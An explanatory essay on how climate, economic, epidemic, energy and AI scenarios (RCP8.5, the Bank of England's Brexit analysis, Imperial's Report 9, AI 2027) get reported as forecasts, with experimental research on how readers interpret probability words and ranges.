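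On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which had not admitted this.

Other outlets made similar mistakes. The New York Post reported that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". The site theweather.net ran the headline *Scientists rule out the most frightening forecast* over an article explaining that the result of such work "is not a single prediction". Before Trump's post, The Times of London had written that the old scenario's warming was "no longer considered likely", wrongly implying that the scenario's developers had once considered it likely.

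On 20 May the IPCC issued a correction saying that several reports had wrongly attributed the scenario paper to it. The IPCC said that it does not run models or conduct its own research, and that it owns neither the new scenarios nor the old ones. It described SSP5-8.5 as the most extreme of five "illustrative scenarios" in its last assessment. It did not address the claim that the projections had been wrong.

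That claim fails for the same reason that the town planner's figure of 160 megawatts could not be proved wrong if the data centre never opened. Governments adopted climate policies and renewable energy became cheap, so the conditions RCP8.5 assumes did not occur, and the warming projected for them remains untested. In FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), Van Vuuren compares scenarios to planning a long drive. A driver setting out allows for a traffic jam, and is not mistaken to do so even if the range of possible arrival times narrows as the trip goes on and the jam never happens.

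The Trump administration had earlier made a better criticism. In an executive order of May 2025, it complained that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 although scientists warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather and Peters had argued the same. But if RCP8.5 was never likely, its failure to happen is no surprise and discredits only the people who had presented it as likely. They had in effect made a forecast, and it is fair to score them on it, but their misreading also made the second one easier to make.

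An assistant that searches the web for "was RCP8.5 wrong?" can find both misreadings in well-known outlets. A good answer would separate three questions that the coverage conflated: whether the scenario was a prediction, whether its assumptions were reasonable in 2011, and whether other people misused it.

### Baseline or worst case?

Roger Pielke Jr., of the American Enterprise Institute, reviewed the May coverage in *Not the Droids You are Looking For*. He calls "WRONG!" just about the only accurate part of Trump's post, but his complaint is that the extreme scenarios were implausible from the start, which is different from saying that a prediction failed.

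Pielke also rejects the description of RCP8.5 as a "worst case". An unrealistic baseline distorts every estimate of a policy's effect measured against it, whereas an extreme case run as a stress test does little harm. Riahi told the Associated Press in May that RCP8.5 "was never a likely case". Pielke asks why, if so, nobody objected when it became the only baseline in the model runs for the 2013 IPCC assessment.

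The 2011 papers partly support Pielke. Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a baseline and used it as one in their own tests of climate policy. Van Vuuren now says it "was always this low-probability, high-impact case", but the 2011 overview gave it no likelihood. However, the overview called it a high baseline and said RCP6 could serve as a medium one, so anyone who wanted a more typical scenario without climate policy had an alternative.

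The disagreement also affects the numbers. Pielke sees both SSP5-8.5 and the new Medium scenario as baselines, so Pielke compares 4.8°C, the figure for SSP5-8.5 in one of the IPCC's tables, with 2.6°C for Medium, a drop of 2.2°C. The Associated Press compared the highest old scenario with the highest new one and reported a drop of one degree, which shows how far the top of the explored range has moved. Pielke's comparison is meant to show how much the default future has changed, but part of the 2.2°C is the effect of policy, because Medium includes the climate policies in force in 2025 and SSP5-8.5 included none.

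Other scientists defend keeping high-end scenarios in use. In May, three of them conceded on the Climate Brink blog that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible", even in 2011, but thought a doubling had been possible. They also argued that researchers now expect some kinds of damage at lower temperatures than before, so the harms in the old RCP8.5 studies "remain very much in play". Schmidt defended high-end scenarios again in 2026. McSweeney and colleagues add that some risks appear only at high levels of warming, and that warming could release more greenhouse gases from natural sources, so a given amount of human emissions might heat the planet more than modellers first assumed.

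These are good reasons to run a high scenario, and none requires calling it business as usual. A city, for example, needs such a scenario to find out whether its sea wall would survive an extreme case.

### The September dispute over "forecasts"

In a New York Times opinion piece on 22 September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells accepted that RCP8.5 was falling out of use, then described "a new round of forecasts from the climate science community" as alarming. Pielke replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that there were no such forecasts. The piece's figures came from an explainer Hausfather had written for Carbon Brief, and results from the full climate models would not be available for some time.

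Pielke was right about the word, and it is striking that Hausfather, who had objected to "business as usual" in 2020, put their name to it. The piece did state a condition, however. It put the odds of 3°C of warming at about even by 2100 and three in four by 2150 under "today's policies and pathways". In the notation used earlier, the first figure is

P(T ≥ 3°C by 2100 | Medium) ≈ 0.5

The writers introduced these odds with the question "How likely is this future?", which states no condition, although the answer also depends on whether today's policies last. They could have written "If climate policies stay as they were in 2025, the odds of reaching 3°C by 2100 are about even", which is accurate and hardly any longer.

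The figures for 2150 have a further problem. Up to 2100, modellers work out emissions from assumptions about population, energy and policy. After that, van Vuuren and colleagues extend each path by stylized rules, so that scientists can study slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets. Pielke therefore has a strong case that the odds for 2150 can't come from conventional modelling of today's policies, as the opinion piece claimed they did.

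Pielke's larger charge is that the extensions covertly bring back RCP8.5. In a companion post, Hausfather gave a roughly 70% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under High. Pielke calculates that total carbon dioxide emissions under High by then would be about the same as those under RCP8.5 by 2100. Similar totals should produce broadly similar warming, so the result is not suspicious in itself, but it can mislead readers who overlook the date or the assumption that emissions keep rising for another 125 years.

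### How news media name and explain scenarios

The history of RCP8.5 shows who wrote what and when, but not why the misreading spread. The word "baseline", the coal boom of the 2000s and the appeal of a dramatic number may all have contributed. They were present at the same time, and no version of the scenario was published without the label for comparison, so their effects can't be separated. The case is also famous because the scenario was misread, so it can't be used to estimate how often scenarios are mistaken for predictions.

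Some evidence on frequency comes from Painter and colleagues, who analysed 252 online articles about the IPCC's three reports of 2021 and 2022, each published within about three days of the relevant report's launch. The articles came from popular news sites in Britain, the United States and India, from a range of African titles and from Reuters. The table gives the share of articles that contained each feature.

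| Feature | Physical science report (103 articles) | Impacts report (67) | Mitigation report (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "scenario" | 48.5% | 22% | 22% |
| The idea of a range of scenarios | 55% | 38% | 19.5% |
| "Prediction" or "forecast" used of scenarios | 24% | 18% | 2% |

Only 18 of the 252 articles, or 7%, explained how researchers calculate the scenarios, and Painter and colleagues counted even a single general sentence as an explanation. Just one article, from India, criticized the scenarios themselves, questioning whether they were fair to poorer countries.

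The 24% measures word use, not errors. In one of the examples, the Guardian wrote that "under the high and very high emissions scenarios" heating "is predicted" to reach 3.6°C and 4.4°C. The verb is wrong, but the sentence keeps the condition, which matters more. An article could avoid both words and still drop the condition without being counted. Painter and colleagues recorded only whether a word appeared, not how prominently, and the two coders checked their agreement on just six articles. All three authors had worked for the IPCC in some capacity.

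Some of the omissions may have started with the press release for the physical science report. The report's summary used the word "scenario" or "scenarios" 115 times, but the main text of the release used neither. Painter and colleagues note that reporters normally follow such releases closely.

The 2% for the mitigation report is the most useful clue about causes. Of the three summaries, only this report's stated explicitly that its projections were "neither predictions nor forecasts", and Painter and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the low figure. The word "scenario" was as common in coverage of this report as in coverage of the impacts report, so the low figure does not simply reflect fewer mentions of scenarios. But the mitigation report was about ways of cutting emissions, so reporters had fewer temperatures to present as predictions, and the idea of a range of scenarios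 appeared only half as often as in coverage of the impacts report. The 2011 overview of the RCPs had carried much the same disclaimer but did not prevent the "business as usual" label, perhaps because few people outside the field read it. Painter and colleagues recommend repeating the message in the material journalists read, including press releases.

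## Economic, epidemic, energy and AI scenarios reported as forecasts

RCP8.5 came to be seen as a prediction over several years, as researchers and journalists repeated a loose label, but this can happen much faster. On 28 November 2018 the Bank of England published scenarios for Britain's departure from the European Union, and news outlets called them forecasts the same day. The Bank's executive summary included a disclaimer, which its governor, Mark Carney, repeated to reporters.

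### The Bank of England's 8% fall

The Bank of England's *EU withdrawal scenarios and monetary and financial stability* (2018) set out four main scenarios. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for the analysis before MPs voted on Prime Minister Theresa May's withdrawal deal with the EU. The table compares gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) at the end of 2023 in each scenario with two baselines.

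| Scenario | Main assumptions | Against the Bank's November 2018 forecast | Against the trend before the 2016 referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close partnership | A deal, with no customs checks | +1¾% | −1¼% |
| Less close partnership | A deal, with customs checks from 2021 | −¾% | −3¾% |
| Disruptive | No deal and no transition period | −4¾% | −7¾% |
| Disorderly | The same, plus four worst-case assumptions | −7¾% | −10½% |

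The 8% in the headlines is yet another measure, the largest fall in GDP from its level in early 2019 in the disorderly scenario. In the disruptive scenario, where Britain also leaves without a deal, the largest fall is 3%. The disorderly scenario also assumes that Britain loses the EU's trade agreements with other countries, that its border systems can't cope, that investors demand much higher returns for holding British assets, and that forced selling spreads through other markets. So "GDP will fall 8% if there is no deal" misstates the analysis because it includes the no-deal condition but omits these other assumptions.

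The Bank wrote that its analysis "includes scenarios not forecasts" and warned that the ranges between scenarios left out the ordinary uncertainty of economic forecasting, such as changes in the world economy. It was more confident about the gaps between scenarios, because a shock from abroad would push all the scenarios in the same direction. For example, a world recession might make every figure in the table too high but still leave the close partnership about 9½ percentage points ahead of the disorderly exit. News reports that led with the 8% therefore gave readers a less reliable figure than the gap between two scenarios.

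At the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2018), a Telegraph reporter asked about "these forecasts". "You dropped the 'F' word in there," Carney replied. The disorderly scenario was meant to check that banks could survive it, and he said they could. He called the scenario unlikely without giving a probability, and pointed out that combining worst cases makes it less likely that all of them will happen. If each of the four extra assumptions independently had a 50% chance of holding after a no-deal exit, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. But they are linked, since chaos at the ports would also frighten investors, so the chance would be higher.

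TheJournal.ie's *Pound could crash and economy shrink under no-deal Brexit* called the 8% the Bank's "forecast" for a disorderly Brexit and later its "prediction", though it did mention the worst-case assumptions. Maguire's New Statesman article *Be afraid* (2018) referred to the Bank's "five-year forecasts". Its headline said that a no-deal Brexit "would mean a 2008-style recession", and the line below said that the economy shrank in every scenario. That confuses being smaller than an earlier trend with shrinking. The earlier trend was growth of about 2% a year, so an economy 3¾% below it at the end of 2023 would still be more than 10% larger than in mid-2016.

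BBC News' *Bank warns no-deal could see UK sink into recession* did better. It said that the Bank did not expect the scenario, listed the main assumptions and noted that the Bank had given no probability. But it described the 8% as a fall "against its current forecast", which is the wrong baseline. It also said interest rates would reach 4%, which was their three-year average in the scenario; the peak was 5½%. Anyone checking a summary therefore has to check its numbers as well as whether it presents the scenario as a forecast.

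In a House of Lords exchange the next day, politicians picked single results from the Bank's ranges (Parallel Parliament, *Brexit*, 2018). The minister, Lord Bates, said the economy could do better than the Bank's latest forecast under a partnership like the government's deal. Another peer said GDP would be nearly 4% below the pre-referendum trend under the terms closest to May's deal. Both figures are in the Bank's report, but Lord Bates was using the close partnership and the more recent baseline, while the peer was using the less close partnership and the older baseline. Neither gave the range. Later in the exchange, Lord Forsyth called it misleading to present the scenarios as forecasts, and Lord Bates agreed.

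In September 2019 Carney told MPs that the worst case was now a fall of 5.5%, because businesses and ports had made preparations. Baynes (2019) called this a "revised forecast" in the Independent article *Brexit*. The Bank had changed the scenario's assumptions to reflect what had happened since, and was not admitting that the earlier figure of 8% was a mistake. Britain left in January 2020 with a deal and a transition period, so neither figure was tested.

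### Report 9 and 510,000 deaths

A change of assumptions caused much more confusion in March 2020. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London used a computer simulation to estimate how the new coronavirus would spread through Great Britain and the United States. The simulated people had households, schools and workplaces, and could infect one another. In the main runs, each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of those infected died. The team then varied the public health response.

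| Assumed response in Great Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No controls, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: distancing the whole population whenever intensive-care cases rise, plus other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years |

Ferguson and colleagues introduced the first row with the words "in the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Estimated deaths ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 as they varied the initial rate of spread from 2.0 to 2.6. This scenario range leaves out a larger uncertainty about the fatality rate, which the team put between 0.4% and 1.4% with 95% probability. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the estimate of 510,000 could be anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000, even with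 no controls.

The condition started to disappear from news coverage within hours. LBC's *Coronavirus* (2020), published just after midnight on 17 March, had the headline "Scientists predict 250,000 deaths in Britain". Its first sentence said that these deaths would follow "unless more draconian measures are adopted", but anyone who read only the headline saw an unconditional forecast.

Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Soon afterwards Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told Parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. In a White House transcript of a 26 March briefing, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the US government's response, recalled "the report that said there would be 500,000 deaths in the UK" and said that the team had "adjusted that number" to 20,000. The Washington Examiner (2020) reported the same day that the "expected death toll" had fallen from 500,000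 to 20,000 or less.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths still applied to the scenario in the table's top row. Ferguson was now using the bottom row because Britain had adopted suppression, and 20,000 deaths was well within the range already published for that scenario. The Washington Times (2020) published his explanation two days later.

The misreading affected the science as well as the headlines. Birx said the models' predictions "don't match the reality on the ground" in China, South Korea or Italy, and suggested that either a great many infections had gone unnoticed or the models had transmission "completely wrong". Unnoticed infections were a real question at the time, but all three countries had imposed controls, so their low case counts could not test a projection for a country that did nothing.

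Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths was a forecast that can be tested, because the condition it depended on was met by then. It was too low, since Britain's official death count passed 20,000 before the end of April. Most of the criticism, however, was wrongly directed at a different figure.

In July Ferguson told the New Statesman (2020) that 500,000 deaths were "never really going to happen", and that policy had changed because of the 250,000 deaths projected under mitigation. The report itself had called the 500,000 scenario "unlikely". The mitigation figure was closer to a forecast, since it was based on roughly the course that Britain was considering. Claims that Ferguson had predicted 500,000 deaths kept circulating, and The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking outlet, rated one of them misleading.

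### The October 2020 chart

The British government made a similar figure harder to interpret that autumn by showing it on television before viewers could look up its purpose or assumptions. On 31 October 2020, as the prime minister announced a second lockdown in England, officials showed a chart of winter scenarios in which the highest curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The modellers had drawn up the curves weeks earlier for worst-case planning, assuming that policy and behaviour would not change.

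The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, responded on 5 November that the government had not consistently published supporting information in good time, and that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence. A reporter who doubted a headline about Report 9 could open the document and find the condition, but at first nobody outside government could check the chart in this way.

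### Oil demand and data centres

Energy outlooks tend to lose a different element. Their authors usually publish several scenarios with equal standing, and readers choose one.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2025* brought back a Current Policies Scenario after several years without one. This scenario counts only policies already in force and makes cautious assumptions about how fast new technologies spread. In it, oil demand keeps growing to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050. The report's Stated Policies Scenario also counts policies that governments have announced but not yet adopted, and in it oil demand peaks around 2030. The IEA wrote that none of its scenarios was a forecast. Some coverage nevertheless treated the 113 million barrels as the agency's new outlook and said it had abandoned its prediction of a peak, although the Stated Policies Scenario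 still included one.

The name "current policies" makes it easy to report the scenario as a forecast, much as "business as usual" did for RCP8.5. The scenario would be the default outcome only if governments stopped adopting new policies.

In a December 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put American data centres' electricity use in 2028 at between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 6.7% to 12% of the national total, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The low and high ends come from different assumptions about how many AI chips manufacturers ship, how heavily operators use them and how efficiently they cool them. The US Department of Energy announced the 6.7% to 12% range as the share that data centres were expected to consume.

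The announcement gave both ends of the scenario range but made it sound like a prediction interval, although the laboratory gave no probability for it. An assistant that called the midpoint, about 450 TWh, "the forecast" would be adding its own judgement, and a planner deciding whether to build a power station might act on that figure.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. It is the closest to a forecast of the cases here, because its authors offered it as their best guess and published estimates of when each step might happen.

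Even so, the year in the title was the single year they thought most likely for the key advances. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the advances a 50% chance of having happened, were later. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

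In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The authors also added a note to the scenario's website explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved later, but by less than the three years that readers would have assumed if they took 2027 as the original prediction, because the median had started later than 2027.

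Unlike the other cases, *AI 2027* can fairly be scored on its dates, as long as the score uses the probabilities it gave and not the year in its title.

### Do publishers invite the misreading?

| What the source gave | How others restated it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An 8% fall in GDP after no deal, under worst-case assumptions | Maguire: one of the Bank's "forecasts" | The scenario became a forecast, and the headline dropped the worst-case assumptions |
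| The same 8%, measured from early 2019 | BBC News: 8% "against its current forecast" | The baseline; the scenario's status survived |
| A worst case of 5.5% after better preparation | Baynes: a "revised forecast" | New assumptions looked like a corrected prediction |
| About 250,000 deaths under mitigation | LBC headline: scientists "predict" 250,000 deaths | The condition |
| 510,000 deaths with no controls | Washington Examiner: an "expected death toll", later cut to 20,000 | The condition, so two scenarios looked like one failed forecast |
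| Oil demand of 113 million barrels a day under current policies | Some coverage: the IEA's new outlook | The other scenarios |
| 325 to 580 TWh for data centres, depending on assumptions | Department of Energy: the expected share of electricity | The assumptions behind the range |
| 2027 as the most likely single year | Some readers: the predicted year | The probability of every other year |

As with RCP8.5, these well-known cases can't show how often each error happens. The people who restated scenarios as forecasts weren't always careless, either. In *Ten myths from the ‘no-deal’ Project Fear*, the economist David Paton mocked the Bank for "sheepishly" claiming afterwards that the 8% was never a forecast, and argued that Carney "surely knew the headlines it would generate". The first charge is wrong, since the disclaimer was in the report from the start. The second is harder to dismiss,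 because the report's first chart drew the disorderly scenario on the same axes as the Bank's actual forecast, and a fall deeper than in the financial crisis was always going to lead the news.

Carney said in PoliticsHome's *Bank of England chief Mark Carney hits back* (2018) that MPs had demanded the analysis and the Bank had no right to withhold it. That explains why the Bank published the number, but not why it presented it as it did. The Bank could have put the 3% beside the 8% wherever the larger figure appeared, so readers could see at a glance how much depended on the four extra assumptions.

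The Imperial team's wording was looser. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths" in an unmitigated epidemic, and used "predict" throughout the report for results that depended on a policy. In the report's press release, Imperial College London's *COVID-19*, Ferguson promised "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat countries now face". A journalist who then wrote "scientists predict" was using the scientists' own verb. *AI 2027* went further and put a year in its title, which probably influenced readers more than any footnote about medians could.

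Publishers therefore deserve part of the blame, though the BBC covered the same Bank report on the same day and told readers plainly that the scenario was not what the Bank expected. An assistant has an easier job than the BBC or LBC because it has no headline to fit and can usually open the original source. In most of these cases, the missing condition was within a sentence or two of the number.

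## Experiments on how readers understand ranges, probability words and stories

Unlike documented cases, experiments can measure how often ordinary readers misunderstand a statement and what wording would help. Researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same information in different forms and compare their answers. Many experiments have tested probability words and numerical ranges, and some have tested stories about the future, but very few have tested scenarios.

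### Probability words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether people understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of probabilities beside each term.

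| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. People who see only the words tend to think that climate scientists are less sure than they are.

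Putting numbers in the sentence helped only moderately, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The table of definitions helped less. Budescu and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest probability that each term could mean, and only 6% of people with access to the table gave a range for "very likely" that stayed above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. An assistant would therefore probably help its readers much more by writing "very likely (at least 90%)" than by linking to a glossary.

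The result for "very unlikely" may partly reflect readers' trouble with grammar rather than with the term. The researchers rewrote several sentences to test each term equally often, and some ended up with double negatives, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

A larger study in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, also found that people read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that adding numbers reduced this error. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's climate attitudes and their interpretations, but a 2012 follow-up found one.

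Budescu (2016) proposed that IPCC authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows it, for example "Likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports this. People who saw narrow ranges beside "very likely" themselves gave ranges 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the standard ranges.

Everyday hedges are vaguer than the IPCC's terms. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites research in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%. Teigen also explains that "it is possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is not certain" draws attention to it not happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind. A summarizer who swaps one phrase for the other can therefore change what readers conclude without changing the probability.

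Using numbers instead of probability words has a drawback, because people also use the words as advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in two experiments that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Numbers made forecasters more credible than words did only when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate. Words made them more credible when a low-probability forecast proved accurate, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

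Leaving out the qualifier makes a claim sound broader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) studied unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such claims more general and credible than most scientists did, and two leading language models rated them even higher.

### What people imagine inside a range

Readers given only a range have to guess which values inside it are most likely. Three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that these guesses vary a lot. Some people imagine something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Other research suggests that many people treat every value in the range as about equally likely.

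This can affect decisions. The town planner's 90% interval for demand is 100 to 145 megawatts. If demand follows a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, the chance that it will exceed 140 megawatts is about 10%. If all values inside the range are equally likely, and the remaining 10% is split evenly above and below, the chance is 15%. A town whose substation can supply only 140 megawatts might accept the first risk and not the second.

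People who are good with numbers don't reliably imagine the same distribution inside a range. Dieckmann and colleagues found that they were more likely to imagine a bell curve, but Rinne and Mazzocco, in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, found that they were more likely to assume a flat distribution, although their estimates were more accurate overall. In two later studies, reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann and other researchers found that people's worldviews also influenced what they imagined inside an ambiguous range. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

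Dieckmann and colleagues found that readers interpreted a range more alike when it came with a best estimate, which led more of them to imagine a bell curve, or with a simple graph. Both additions are useful for a prediction interval, but they could mislead readers of a scenario range, whose middle may have no special status. An assistant that adds a midpoint to the 325–580 TWh range for data centres may lead readers to imagine a bell curve that no one calculated. This is an inference, because the experiments used ranges that expressed a forecast's precision.

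Reporting only one end of a range also steers readers. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a shortfall, though both could describe 150 people. Similarly, "up to 580 TWh" and "at least 325 TWh" would give readers quite different impressions of the data-centre projection.

### Ranges misread as certain

Some readers don't realize that a range expresses uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, ran three experiments with weather forecasts that gave a temperature with an 80% prediction interval. The intervals helped people make precautionary decisions and identify unreliable forecasts. But when the researchers drew the interval as a bracket, some people thought its top was the daytime high and its bottom the night-time low.

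Joslyn and Savelli report in a 2021 review, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, that 36% of participants misread the bracket even though it came with a prominent key explaining each number. The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic, but the error rate stayed about the same. Some people made the same mistake with a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus figure, even though they had to do arithmetic to get the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the graphic with words and numbers, 94% of people read the forecast correctly.

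Joslyn and Savelli call this the "deterministic construal error". They suggest that people find it easier to think about one outcome than several with different chances, and settle on the simpler reading before noticing the other. The mistake is easier to make when the simpler reading is familiar, like the daily high and low that weather sites often show. Many people likewise take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

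The best-known example is the hurricane forecast cone, a map that shows where the centre of a storm may go. The cone widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain, but many people, including some emergency managers, have thought the storm itself was growing. Others think places just outside the cone are completely safe, although about a third of storm tracks leave it.

Maps that show several possible storm paths instead of a cone make readers less likely to think the storm is growing. But they create another problem, because conspicuous features of a display influence how novices interpret it (Padilla and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*). Joslyn and Savelli report that people expect more damage if one of the lines crosses their location, although the lines are only a sample of the possible paths. A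 set of scenarios is also a small sample of possible futures, so readers could easily give undue weight to the scenario closest to their own circumstances.

Most experiments can't detect this kind of error because participants learn at the start that the display is about uncertainty. Readers who see the same chart in a news story get no such warning, so they may misread it more often than the published results suggest.

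The advantage of intervals does not seem to depend on higher education. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that intervals improved decisions among a broad group of users as well as among undergraduates.

### Does stating uncertainty reduce trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the audience's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust among 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

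In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or past global warming. Everyone saw an estimate. One group also saw a range, and another read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Estimate alone | With a range | With the verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
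| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In the four online experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and did not measurably lower trust in its source. The verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers trusted an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" as much as a plain 3.9%.

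A fall in trust isn't necessarily bad. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, readers who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain are right to rely on it less once they know. But the wording "it could be somewhat higher or lower" gives them no way to judge how much less.

When the researchers added a small hedge, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", readers saw no more uncertainty than in the bare number. An assistant that replaces a range with "about" therefore removes the uncertainty for most readers, even if the sentence is technically hedged.

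The format of a range may also affect how much readers trust a number. One experiment described a fall in unemployment of 116,000 in several ways. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the estimate did not significantly lower trust in the number, but giving only the range did, and so did "±99,000". The next experiment, on migration, found no significant drop for the plus-or-minus format, so writers shouldn't read too much into the difference between that format and a written-out range.

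Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) extended this work from figures about the past or present to projections in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of older Covid patients who needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the source.

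They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily Covid deaths (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or the number expected the following week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). The range did not significantly reduce trust in either case. The verbal statement again lowered trust in the number, though not in the people who produced it.

Some readers may have kept their trust when shown a range because they paid little attention to it. In the second Kerr study, people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who saw only the estimate did. In one of the 2020 experiments, doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed.

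People seem to use the width of a range when they make decisions. In the two experiments in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants allocated resources using forecasts of night-time temperatures. They chose more cautiously when the forecasters said they were less confident and when the displayed range of outcomes was wider, and the width had the larger effect. These results suggest that people can take in both likelihood and confidence, which is encouraging for the IPCC's practice of reporting them separately.

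Other research on trust has found mixed results. Kerr and colleagues cite a Covid study in which a range around projected deaths reduced general trust in scientists, and studies of earthquake and climate projections in which stating uncertainty increased trust. An average effect near zero can also result from readers reacting in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier work on environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

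### Point forecasts and fan charts

Most experiments on trust end before participants learn whether the number was right. This is a serious gap for forecasts, because a range may be most valuable after a miss. In the Bank of England working paper *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a miss. The question mattered in practice because a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had recommended that the Bank stop using fan charts.

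McMahon and colleagues first showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Participants had to identify the most likely value and the chance that inflation would fall within a given range. The table gives the public's adjusted scores.

| Format | Correct on the most likely value | Correct on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 80% | Not shown in the chart |
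| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 50% |
| Central line with a 99% range | 81% | 17% |
| Dots for nine experts' best guesses | 78% | Not shown in the chart |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer-style dial | 86% | 42% |

Fan charts did well on both questions, and people found them easier to understand than anything except a point forecast. People answered slightly more accurately overall with the dial, but found it the hardest to understand. The 17% figure for the 99% range may be too harsh, because the researchers considered another answer understandable, though not strictly correct. Even with the fan chart, half of the public got the probability wrong, although the text beside it explained what both bands meant.

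The point forecast misled people in a different way. When asked how much uncertainty the chart showed, half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell, while the other half thought there was little. More than three-quarters then gave a specific probability that inflation would fall within a given range, although they couldn't work one out from the chart.

In the second part, 1,600 people predicted inflation in an imaginary economy. They saw a central bank forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and revised their predictions. The researchers then revealed the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and let people revise again. Afterwards the bank published an updated forecast.

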